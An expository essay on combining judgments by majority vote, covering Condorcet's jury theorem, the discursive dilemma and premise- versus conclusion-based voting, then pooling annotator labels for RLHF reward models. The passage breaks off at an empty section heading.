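# Voting on Reasons or on Conclusions: Accuracy in Judgment Aggregation, Human Feedback and AI Ensembles

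## The jury theorem and votes on connected questions

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on several connected questions into one set of judgments. For example, a court must decide what the defendant did and what the law required before it can decide liability, and a university committee considers a candidate's teaching and research before it grants tenure. Such a group can vote on each part and deduce the answer, or vote on the answer directly, and the two methods sometimes give opposite results from the same opinions. When the main question has a true answer, researchers usually compare how often each method finds it by using a theorem about majorities that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem also underlies some common practices in AI, where developers pool labels from several human annotators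 or take a majority vote among several models.

### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose that n voters, with n odd and greater than 1, judge a single proposition. Each voter, independently of the others, has the same probability p of judging it correctly, where p is above one half but below 1. This probability is called the voter's competence. Then the majority is right with a probability greater than p, and that probability approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

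Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, build the formula up in steps. The chance that k particular voters are right and the other n − k are wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) ways of picking k voters out of n, and a majority needs at least (n + 1)/2 of them. So:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

For three voters with p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly higher than 0.6. With 101 such voters, the probability rises to about 0.98 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large group settles near 0.6, which is above one half. For voters with p = 0.4, the share settles near 0.4, and the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

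The theorem applies only if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the fact that makes an answer correct may be logical, empirical or normative. Questions of taste may have no such fact, and whether moral questions do is disputed. The entry adds that moral realism is not required, since a standard that a society has constructed for itself is enough if it was in place before the vote. In politics, according to the entry, the main problem is that a question can have more than one meaning. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and an answer can be correct on one reading and wrong on the other.

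Voters need not be equally competent. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that very large groups still approach certainty as long as average competence exceeds one half. Accuracy may not improve steadily as the group grows, however. If two voters with competence 0.6 join one with competence 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.792, so the first voter did better alone. Very specific propositions pose a subtler difficulty. A panel of climate experts may be good at judging whether temperatures will rise, but most of them may well reject the proposition that temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, even when it is true.

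Real groups violate the third condition, that errors are independent, more clearly than the others. Independence affects both how to interpret a vote and how far to trust large groups, but the interpretation is easiest to see if we still assume independence.

### Reading a split vote

The binomial formula gives the chance that a majority will be right before anyone has seen the count. The count itself is further evidence. Suppose that h voters accept a proposition and k reject it, with h the larger number, and write d = h − k for the margin. If the proposition is true, the chance of this particular pattern of votes is pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ. If it is false, the chance is (1 − p)ʰpᵏ. Dividing one by the other leaves (p/(1 − p))ᵈ. Each vote in the minority cancels one in the majority, and only the surplus counts. If the proposition was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the majority is right with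 probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider a panel of fourteen voters, each with probability p = 0.7 of being right. Before the vote, the majority has a 0.938 chance of being right, if a coin toss settles ties. After an 8–6 split, the margin is 2 and ((1 − p)/p)² is about 0.184, so the chance falls to 1/(1 + 0.184), or about 0.845. Two voters who agreed would provide the same amount of evidence.

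Christian List (2004) points out an odd consequence of this in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. A vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. With p = 0.6, the two majorities are right with probability 0.997 and 0.992 respectively. The result assumes that p is known. A thousand independent voters with competence 0.6 should give about 600 right answers, and a count of 507 would be so unlikely that anyone who saw it would do better to doubt that p is 0.6 than to trust the verdict.

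List also generalises the formula to uneven prior odds. If the proposition had a prior chance q of being true and the majority accepts it, the probability that it is true becomes

q/(q + (1 − q)((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

The prior can matter a lot when the margin is small. If only one defendant in ten is guilty, an 8–6 vote for guilt from voters with p = 0.7 leaves the chance of guilt at about 0.38, so the majority is more likely wrong than right.

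Both formulas also assume that voters are equally good at recognising true and false propositions. List shows that without this symmetry the size of the group matters again. Suppose jurors vote "guilty" 60% of the time when the defendant is guilty, and "not guilty" 80% of the time when the defendant is innocent. An almost even split in a large jury is then evidence of guilt, because about 60% of jurors should vote "guilty" if the defendant is guilty and only 20% if the defendant is innocent, and 50% is much closer to 60%. If the narrow margin stays the same as the jury grows, the probability of guilt rises towards 1, or falls towards 0 if the two rates are swapped.

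Disagreement is normal even when the majority is almost certain to be right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but there are at least two advisers on each side in about 61% of cases.

### Correlated errors

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. Jurors who have all heard the same witness lie convincingly will tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that make votes correlated, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and heat or noise in the room.

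The standard measure of the damage is the effective number of votes: how many independent votes carry the same information as a given set of correlated ones. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' errors, so that ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always right or wrong together. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive the measure from the variance of the share of correct votes. For independent voters that variance is p(1 − p)/n. Correlation adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for every pair, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A smaller group of independent voters would show the same variance if its size were

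n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0.2, an invented figure, nine voters count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.2) = 9/2.6, or about 3.5 independent votes, and ninety-nine count as about 4.8. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero while ρ stays the same, so the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 5.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached a similar conclusion about numerical estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". The correlations among AI models can be much higher than 0.2. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that one panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

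Bertalanič and Fortuna roughly estimate accuracy from the effective number of voters by treating the count of correct votes as normally distributed. On that approximation, nine independent voters with p = 0.6 give a correct majority about 73% of the time. With ρ = 0.2, the figure drops to about 65%, and adding voters would not raise it above about 68%.

The effective number of votes is a good first estimate of how much a group's agreement is worth, but it can mislead about how often the group will be right. The formula matches the variance of the vote, while the accuracy of a majority depends on which voters err together and when. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three advisers in which all are right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right the remaining 20%. Each adviser has competence 0.7 and the correlation is about 0.52, so the formula equates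 the panel to about one and a half independent votes. Yet its majority is right 80% of the time, against 78.4% for three independent advisers of the same competence. This is because the panel's errors come either singly, when the other two advisers outvote the mistaken one, or all together, when two errors would already have made the majority wrong.

Jurors' errors may well be independent once we hold fixed the evidence they share. But the theorem then requires their competence to exceed one half for every body of evidence they might face, and it won't when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry presents this as a basic tension between the independence and competence conditions. Suppose the evidence misleads in one trial in ten, and jurors are right 75% of the time in ordinary trials and 30% of the time in misleading ones. Overall they are right about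 70% of the time, and a larger jury still does better than a smaller one. But its accuracy levels off at 90%, because a larger jury is more likely to be wrong in the misleading trials.

### The discursive dilemma

So far the voters have judged a single proposition, but in many decisions the answer to one proposition depends on the answers to others. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) illustrates this with a breach-of-contract case before three judges. Premise P is that the defendant did a certain action, and premise Q is that the defendant had a contractual obligation not to do it. The conclusion, R, is that the defendant is liable. Under legal doctrine, R is true if and only if P and Q are both true. All three judges accept this connection rule, which determines the conclusion once the premises are settled, but they disagree about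 the premises.

| | P: did the action | Q: had a duty not to | R: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Second judge | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Third judge | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority of the court | accepts, 2–1 | accepts, 2–1 | rejects, 2–1 |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, Q and the rule while rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, also known as the doctrinal paradox. It arises whenever each premise has majority support but too few members accept both to form a majority.

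A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises or only on the conclusion. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on each premise and uses the connection rule to deduce the conclusion from the results. Here P and Q each pass by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each member works out the conclusion privately and the group votes only on that. Only the first judge thinks the defendant liable, so the same opinions now produce a verdict for the defendant, by two votes to one.

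The conflict can be sharper when any one premise is enough to support the conclusion. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List imagines a three-member legislature deciding whether to protect a natural habitat. One member favours protection only for scientific reasons, another only for religious reasons, and the third only for economic reasons. The proposal passes unanimously under the conclusion-based procedure, but it fails under the premise-based procedure because each reason loses by two votes to one.

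How often the dilemma arises depends on how opinions are distributed. If each of three judges is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on P and Q, 6 of the 64 possible panels produce it, or about 9%. In List's calculations, the figure rises towards 25% for large groups. It is also sensitive to small departures from equal chances. If each member accepts both premises with probability 0.30, exactly one with probability 0.50 and neither with probability 0.20, a group of 1,001 will almost certainly face the dilemma.

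The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described the problem, in work from 1986 onwards on courts with several judges. In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that it faces any group that tries to base its judgments on reasons, and gave it the wider name. List and Pettit then proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. When propositions are connected in this way, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, give all members equal weight, decide each proposition by the same rule from the votes on it alone, and always return a complete and consistent set of judgments. The premise-based procedure overrides what most members think about the conclusion, and the conclusion-based procedure leaves the group with no collective view of the premises.

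Much of the argument over which sacrifice is better has been about legitimacy. Pettit and the legal theorist Bruce Chapman favour voting on premises because it puts the group's reasons on record, where the people affected can contest them. List sets out a liberal case for voting on conclusions. People who agree that a habitat deserves protection may never agree on why, and an official statement that it is God's creation would alienate an atheist who was happy with the policy.

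Neither argument bears on whether the verdict is true. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, open with the old question of whether we want political outcomes to be right or fair, and a procedure can do well on one and badly on the other. A court that publishes its reasons may still hold an innocent party liable. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the losing side in a vote often accepts the result as legitimate while still believing it mistaken, and that belief makes sense only if the decision can be correct or incorrect regardless of how the group reached it. On that assumption, we can compare the two procedures on accuracy alone, and which is more accurate depends on the group's size, its members' competence and the prior probability that the premises are true.

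## Which procedure is more often right

Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two procedures using a university department's vote on tenure. Everyone agrees that the candidate deserves tenure if and only if her teaching is good enough (P) and her research is good enough (Q). The dean can call one vote on tenure itself (the conclusion-based procedure) or separate votes on teaching and research (the premise-based procedure).

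### The tenure model

In the model, the jury theorem's assumptions hold for each premise, voters have the same competence p on both, and a voter's errors on the two premises are independent. Each premise has a prior probability q of being true, independently of the other. A low q corresponds to a school with demanding standards, where few candidates teach or publish well enough.

The candidate meets both standards with probability q², only the teaching standard with probability q(1 − q), only the research standard with probability q(1 − q), and neither with probability (1 − q)². She deserves tenure only if she meets both.

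Let M be the probability that a majority is right about one premise, from the binomial formula in the previous section. A department that votes on premises reaches the correct verdict with probability:

- M² if both premises are true, because it must be right about both
- 1 − M(1 − M) if exactly one is true, because it errs only by accepting the true premise and the false one together
- 1 − (1 − M)² if neither is true, because it errs only by being wrong about both.

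Under the conclusion-based procedure, the same reasoning applies to each member before anyone counts votes. A member votes correctly on tenure with probability p², 1 − p(1 − p) or 1 − (1 − p)² in the three cases. Substituting that probability for p in the binomial formula gives the majority's accuracy.

With p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and three voters, M = 0.648. If the candidate meets both standards, the premise-based procedure is right with probability 0.648², or 0.420. The conclusion-based procedure is right only if at least two of the three members accept both premises. Each member does so with probability 0.36, so the probability that at least two do is 3 × 0.36² × 0.64 + 0.36³, or 0.295. The table gives the results for the other states and for a department of 101 members.

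| Standards met | Prior chance | Premises, 3 voters | Conclusion, 3 voters | Premises, 101 voters | Conclusion, 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.420 | 0.295 | 0.96 | below 0.01 |
| Exactly one | 0.50 | 0.772 | 0.855 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.876 | 0.931 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Overall | | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The overall figures weight each row by its prior probability. For three voters, the figure is 0.25 × 0.420 + 0.50 × 0.772 + 0.25 × 0.876 = 0.710 for voting on the premises and 0.25 × 0.295 + 0.50 × 0.855 + 0.25 × 0.931 = 0.734 for voting on tenure directly. The small department does slightly better by voting on tenure directly, but the large one does much better by voting on the premises.

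### Right for the right reasons

Some of these verdicts are correct only by accident. A department may deny tenure to a poor teacher who is an excellent researcher because it has mistaken her for an excellent teacher and a poor researcher. If we count only verdicts that the group reaches with no mistake on either premise, the premise-based procedure is always at least as good as the conclusion-based one.

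The conclusion-based procedure is right for the right reasons when more than half of the members are right about both premises. In that case, more than half are right about P and more than half are right about Q, so the premise-based procedure is also right for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure can also be right for the right reasons when the conclusion-based procedure is not. If one of three members is right about both premises, another only about P and the third only about Q, the majority is right about each premise, but only one member is right about both. This argument compares the procedures on the same set of opinions, so it holds whatever the members' competence.

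In the worked case, three voters have a 0.42 chance of being right for the right reasons if they vote on the reasons, and a 0.30 chance if they vote on the conclusion. With 101 voters, the chances are 0.96 and less than 0.01. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that, as the group grows, this gap approaches 1 if p, each voter's chance of judging a given reason correctly, is between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.71), and approaches 0 if p is higher.

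How much this matters depends on whether the group values sound reasons or only correct verdicts. Bovens and Rabinowicz add a complication, which they credit to Peter Pagin. If knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable method, as reliabilists hold, then the conclusion-based procedure would sometimes be the better source of collective knowledge, because it is sometimes more reliable.

### When errors cancel out

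When a premise is false, a member can make mistakes and still vote correctly on the conclusion. If the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, a member who gets both facts wrong will still oppose tenure. With p = 0.6, only 36% of members are right about both premises, but 76% vote correctly on tenure. The premise-based procedure counts the two mistakes separately, so that member's vote for her teaching is added to the votes of colleagues who misjudged only her teaching, and may help form a majority for the false premise.

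Mistakes cannot cancel out in this way when both premises are true, because any mistake then leads a member to vote against tenure. List shows that the premise-based procedure is therefore at least as accurate when both premises are true, and that the conclusion-based procedure is at least as accurate when one or both are false. The two procedures disagree only in a discursive dilemma, when voting on the premises grants tenure and voting on the conclusion denies it. Which procedure is more accurate overall thus depends only on how often the candidate deserves tenure when a dilemma occurs.

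In a dilemma among three voters, each premise has passed by two votes to one, a margin of 1. If q = 0.5, the formula for reading a split vote gives each premise a probability p of being true, so both are true with probability p². The premise-based procedure does better only if p² exceeds 0.5, so p must exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. With p = 0.6, the candidate deserves tenure in only 36% of dilemmas, so the department should side with the majority on the conclusion.

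A higher prior changes this. When p = 0.6 and q is above about 0.62, List's formula for uneven prior odds gives a probability of more than one half that both premises are true.

Larger groups usually produce larger margins. If 101 voters with p = 0.6 accept each premise by 52 to 49, each is true with probability 0.77 when q = 0.5, and both are true with probability 0.60. Even these narrow majorities justify tenure. This explains why Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the premise-based procedure is more accurate over most of the range, but that the conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are unlikely to be true.

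It also suggests a rule that should beat both procedures if p and q are known. The rule is to work out the probability of each premise from its margin, multiply the two probabilities, and accept the conclusion if the product exceeds one half. *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2004) considers a "sophisticated" version of the premise-based procedure that also takes the size of each majority into account.

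### Large groups and many premises

List shows that if both premises are true, then as the group grows without limit, the share of members who accept each premise settles near p, and the share who accept both settles near p². When p is between 0.5 and √0.5, a majority therefore accepts each premise, but only a minority accepts both. The probability that the premise-based procedure reaches the right verdict and the conclusion-based procedure reaches the wrong one then approaches 1, as does the probability of a dilemma.

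If at least one premise is false, both procedures' probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows, and it rises faster under the conclusion-based procedure. If p is above √0.5, both probabilities approach 1 whether or not the premises are true. List's result also covers members who are better at judging one premise than the other, as long as both competences are on the same side of the threshold.

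For members below the threshold, the overall accuracy of the conclusion-based procedure therefore approaches 1 − q², the chance that tenure is undeserved. With q = 0.5 this is the 0.75 in the table. With q = 0.1 it would be 0.99, even though the department would deny tenure to practically everyone. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List objects to judging procedures by a single average for this reason. A medical test that always comes back negative is useless, but it is right nearly every time if the disease is rare. The average measures how often the group errs, but a group that cares about recognising deserving candidates also needs to know how often it accepts the conclusion when it is true.

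The threshold rises quickly with the number of premises. If a conclusion requires m premises to be true, a member with competence p on each is right about all of them with probability pᵐ. A large group that votes on the conclusion will therefore accept a true conclusion only if p is above the m-th root of 0.5, which is about 0.79 for three premises, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten.

If ten premises are all true and each member judges each one correctly with probability p = 0.9, only about 35% of members accept all ten, so a large group voting on the conclusion will reject it. A group of three would accept the conclusion about 28% of the time by voting on it directly and 75% of the time by voting on the premises. The premise-based procedure is also less accurate in small groups, because a mistaken majority on any one of the ten premises is enough to reject a true conclusion.

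When either premise is enough, R is true if and only if P or Q is true. R is then false exactly when both premises are false, so the same results hold with true and false exchanged. List gives the example of judges deciding whether they have jurisdiction on either of two grounds. If neither ground applies and p = 0.6, a judge correctly rejects both with probability 0.36, so about 64% of a large court will find jurisdiction on at least one ground. A vote on the conclusion would almost certainly give the wrong answer, whereas separate votes on the two grounds would almost certainly give the right one. If at least one ground does apply, errors can cancel out and the conclusion-based procedure has the advantage.

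Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger have studied distance-based rules, under which the group adopts whichever consistent set of judgments differs least from its members' own. In the simplest version, which counts disagreements on P, Q and R equally, the group resolves a dilemma by overturning the smallest majority. If both premises are true and p = 0.6, about 60 of every hundred voters accept each premise and 64 reject the conclusion, so the group overturns a premise and wrongly rejects R. When both premises are true, the group converges on the right answer as it grows only if 2p − 1 is greater than 1 − 2p², which requires p to be above about 0.62. That threshold is lower than the conclusion-based procedure's 0.71 but higher than the 0.5 for voting on premises.

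### Errors linked across premises

The model assumes that being right about teaching makes a member no more likely to be right about research. In practice, a member who has read the whole file may well be right about both, and a member who has skimmed it may well be wrong about both. List notes that if each member is always either right about both premises or wrong about both, the dilemma never occurs and the two procedures always agree. Each member's competence on the conclusion is then p, and the jury theorem applies to it directly.

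A weaker link between a member's errors on the two premises has a smaller effect. Let r be the correlation between these errors, as distinct from ρ, the correlation between different members' errors. If both premises are true, the member accepts both with probability p² + rp(1 − p). With p = 0.7, this exceeds one half when r is above about 0.05, so even a slight correlation makes the conclusion-based procedure likely to be right in that case if the group is large. With p = 0.6, r must exceed about 0.58.

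Members may also be better at judging the conclusion than the premises, which reverses List's limit result. In List's example, a space agency's board must decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Experts may sense that something is wrong without knowing which component is faulty. Suppose that one of three components is faulty, and each expert has a 60% chance of suspecting a fault: 30% of blaming the right component and 15% of blaming each of the others. In a large board, about 60% vote against launch, but about 70% or more think each component is sound. The board would therefore clear an unsafe shuttle if it voted on the components.

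List concludes that a group should vote on the premises if its members are better than chance at judging the premises but not the conclusion, and on the conclusion if the reverse is true. When members are better than chance at both, as in most of the cases that Bovens and Rabinowicz consider, we still need the calculations above to compare the procedures for a group of a given size.

### Unequal costs

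Granting tenure to someone who doesn't deserve it may be better or worse than denying it to someone who does. Under an "and" rule, a group that votes on the conclusion makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections than one that votes on the premises. A university worried about its reputation might prefer a vote on the conclusion, as List observes, while a junior academic would prefer a vote on the premises.

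Alabert and Farré (2021), in *The doctrinal paradox*, quantify this trade-off by multiplying the rate of false acceptance by a weight w and the rate of false rejection by 1 − w, then look for the rule with the lowest total. They use the worst-case rate of false acceptance, which occurs when exactly one premise is true. With eleven voters and p = 0.6, the premise-based procedure accepts a true conclusion 57% of the time and a false one 19% of the time. The conclusion-based procedure accepts a true conclusion 17% of the time and a false one 3% of the time.

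Alabert and Farré prove that if false rejections matter at least as much as false acceptances, the premise-based procedure is better than the conclusion-based one for any odd number of voters from three up and any competence p above one half. If false acceptances matter more, the better procedure depends on competence. With three voters, the premise-based procedure is better exactly when p is greater than w. With eleven voters, it is better when w is below about 0.72 if p = 0.6, and below about 0.98 if p = 0.9.

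They also test a compromise, the path-based rule, which accepts the conclusion only if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q. For eleven voters with p = 0.6, this rule is the best of the three when w is between about 0.69 and 0.82.

At equal weights, the premise-based procedure always does better in Alabert and Farré's analysis, whereas Bovens and Rabinowicz found that three voters with p = 0.6 do better to vote on the conclusion. The results differ because Bovens and Rabinowicz count every mistaken verdict equally. With q = 0.5, tenure is undeserved three times out of four, so there are three times as many opportunities for false acceptance as for false rejection. Alabert and Farré instead give equal weight to the two error rates, however often each kind of case comes up. A group with good information about the prior should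 use it, and one without it has some reason to prefer Alabert and Farré's approach.

### Strategic votes

So far, members have voted for what they believe. But a member who opposes tenure because he thinks the candidate is a good teacher but a poor researcher may help her get it by voting honestly on teaching. If members care mainly about getting their own way on the conclusion, they do best under the premise-based procedure by voting for every premise if they favour tenure and against every premise if they don't. List, drawing on work with Franz Dietrich, points out that the two procedures then always give the same verdict. In the department of 101, such strategic voting would cut the accuracy of the premise-based procedure from 0.98 to 0.75.

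Voting on premises may also discourage members from ignoring teaching or bringing in private concerns, as they might if they voted only on tenure. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask whether premise voting gains accuracy in such cases, but leave the question open.

Even members who all want the correct verdict can have reason to vote strategically. A vote changes the outcome only when the others are evenly split, so a rational member should consider what such a split would imply about the candidate. Suppose that 100 colleagues with p = 0.6 vote honestly on tenure and split 50–50. On average, about 36 would vote yes if the candidate met both standards, and only 24 if she met one. A 50–50 split is therefore strong evidence that she deserves tenure, even for a member who privately doubts her research.

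*Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2015) analyses voters of this kind, who share a goal but have different evidence. It proves that in a group of any size, the premise-based procedure can do at least as well as the conclusion-based one. If everyone votes either for all the premises or against all of them, a premise-based ballot works exactly like a vote on the conclusion. Any symmetric equilibrium of the conclusion-based vote (a strategy that no member wants to abandon while the others follow it) therefore has an equivalent under the premise-based procedure.

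The extra options can also help. In one of their examples with three voters and three premises, honest votes on the premises lead to the wrong decision 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best equilibrium when voting on the conclusion.

However, de Clippel and Eliaz find that the advantage almost always disappears in large groups, in contrast to List's result for honest voters. The tenure case shows how this can happen. Suppose p = 0.6, members who accept both premises always vote for tenure, and everyone else does so 28% of the time. The expected share in favour is then about 54% if the candidate meets both standards, 45% if she meets one and 40% if she meets neither, so a large department will almost always decide correctly.

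The dean could get the same result from honest votes by granting tenure whenever more than 30% of members support it. The conclusion-based procedure fails in List's limit because one half is the wrong threshold. A large group's votes on the conclusion still contain enough information to find the right answer, but choosing a better threshold requires a good estimate of p.

Adjusting the thresholds, or quotas, for the premises raises a similar difficulty. De Clippel and Eliaz describe work in which İrem Bozbay, Franz Dietrich and Hans Peters look for quotas, one for each premise, that would make honest voting an efficient equilibrium. When such a pair of quotas exists, it is unique, so the designer must know the voters' competence and the priors precisely and change the quotas whenever either changes.

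### How far back to take the premises

A premise may itself depend on further premises, and the result can depend on which level of premises the group votes on. Bovens and Rabinowicz consider a conclusion that is true if and only if "A or B" and "C or D" are both true. In a group of three, one member might accept only A and C, another only B and D, and the third none of them. If they vote on A, B, C and D separately, each fails by two votes to one, so the conclusion fails too. If they vote on "A or B" and "C or D", both pass by two votes to one, and the conclusion follows.

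Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open how serious this instability is, but the results above suggest how far to break a question down. A vote on "A or B" is a conclusion-based vote on a smaller question. If A and B are both false and members have competence 0.6 on each, 64% of them will wrongly accept "A or B", and a large group would do better to vote on A and B separately. Splitting a question into more basic ones helps only while members can judge those better than chance. The shuttle experts could not do so for individual components, so their board would be safer voting on the shuttle as a whole.

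## Pooling human labels for reward models

Developers can rarely write down a formula for a good answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models using people's judgments. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer uses their labels to train a reward model that can score any response, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Annotators often disagree, so the developer has to pool their judgments at some stage. If they judge responses against a list of criteria, the developer can pool either their views on each criterion or their overall verdicts.

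### Where pooling happens

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

σ(a − b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Training minimises the average of −log σ(winner's score − loser's score), which makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*).

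When several annotators have compared the same pair, the simplest approach is to keep only the majority's choice. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a 3–2 vote then produces the same label as a 5–0 vote. If annotators were independent and right 65% of the time, the label from the 3–2 vote would be right 65% of the time and the label from the 5–0 vote about 96%.

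A soft label records how the annotators' votes split. After a 3–2 vote, the reward model minimises −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), where d is the reward for the majority's choice minus the reward for the other response. This loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which means d is about 0.41. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so that comparison always pushes the model towards more confidence in the majority's choice.

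Even with soft labels, a small lead for one response may mean either that everyone finds the responses similar or that two camps have strong and opposite preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have three to five annotators per comparison. One model, trained on pooled helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, predicted an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 where they strongly favoured different responses. Training on every annotator's label separately did not solve the problem. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each response was better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

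Another approach gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, for cases in which nobody knows the true labels. Huang and colleagues apply it to annotators who can answer "A", "B" or "tie":

1. Start with a guess at the true label of each comparison, such as the share of votes for each answer.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each answer when the true label is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. A comparison that is 70% likely to be a true A counts as 0.7 of one. Also estimate how common each true label is overall.
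3. Recalculate the probability of each true label for each comparison. Multiply how common that label is by the chance that each annotator would then have answered as they did, and divide by the total for all three labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose three annotators have estimated accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and ignore ties. The first prefers A and the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be the better response before the vote, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is then the better response with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though most of the annotators preferred B.

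On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues estimated an average annotator reliability of 0.646, compared with 0.33 for random guessing among the three labels. Their method classed 29% of comparisons as ties and left them out of training, whereas unweighted pooling classed 12% as ties. It also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. On a test of difficult user queries, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6% for one small model but fell from 78.2% to 77.1% for another.

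The Dawid–Skene method estimates each annotator's reliability without an outside check. Annotators score highly by agreeing with others who score highly. If four fifths of them prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, the method will tend to count the minority's preference as error.

Many comparisons have only one label, so the labels can't be pooled item by item. Fitting the reward model pools them instead, because each response must get a single score that fits choices made by different people. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, citing earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, note that the standard fit acts like a Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. In their example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the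 five people like blue best. Blue would have won if green had not been an option.

### When there is a truth to track

Whether it matters that blue lost depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play.

Under the extension model, annotators answer as the system's designers would. OpenAI's researchers took this view when they trained InstructGPT, an early model built with human feedback. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with them.

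Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers facts that the designers don't know. These may be ordinary facts, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or facts about what a community believes, such as whether people find a lyric offensive.

Under the authority model, annotators have a right to a say because of who they are. A random or representative group acts as a small legislature, and the designers have reason to follow its decision even if they think it is wrong.

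Jury reasoning fits best when labels are evidence about ordinary facts, such as whether a dose is right, because the answer doesn't depend on what the annotators think. It can also fit the extension model, where the correct label is the one the designers would have given and disagreement is noise.

The accuracy argument for majority voting does not apply when the public is divided. Suppose that 60% of people find a lyric offensive. A majority of 101 randomly chosen annotators will call it offensive about 98% of the time, just as a jury of that size with competence 0.6 would reach the right answer about 98% of the time. But the 40% who disagree have not made a mistake, and a larger sample makes it more certain that the label will leave out their view. Coyne therefore recommends recording the percentage when the question is about community standards. Under the authority model, majority rule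 may still be a fair way to settle the matter, but the argument for it is about legitimacy rather than accuracy.

Reliability weights make sense for doses, but in a survey of opinion they would penalise people for holding unusual views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that even unweighted majority labels can under-represent some social groups. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI raters to predict the whole distribution of people's preferences rather than search for a single correct label.

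One set of labels may mix all these kinds of questions. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing annotators, instructions and a pooling method for each. For instance, experts could vote on factual accuracy, while a representative sample of people report what they find offensive. The developer would still need to decide how much each dimension counts.

### Error, taste and unstable preferences

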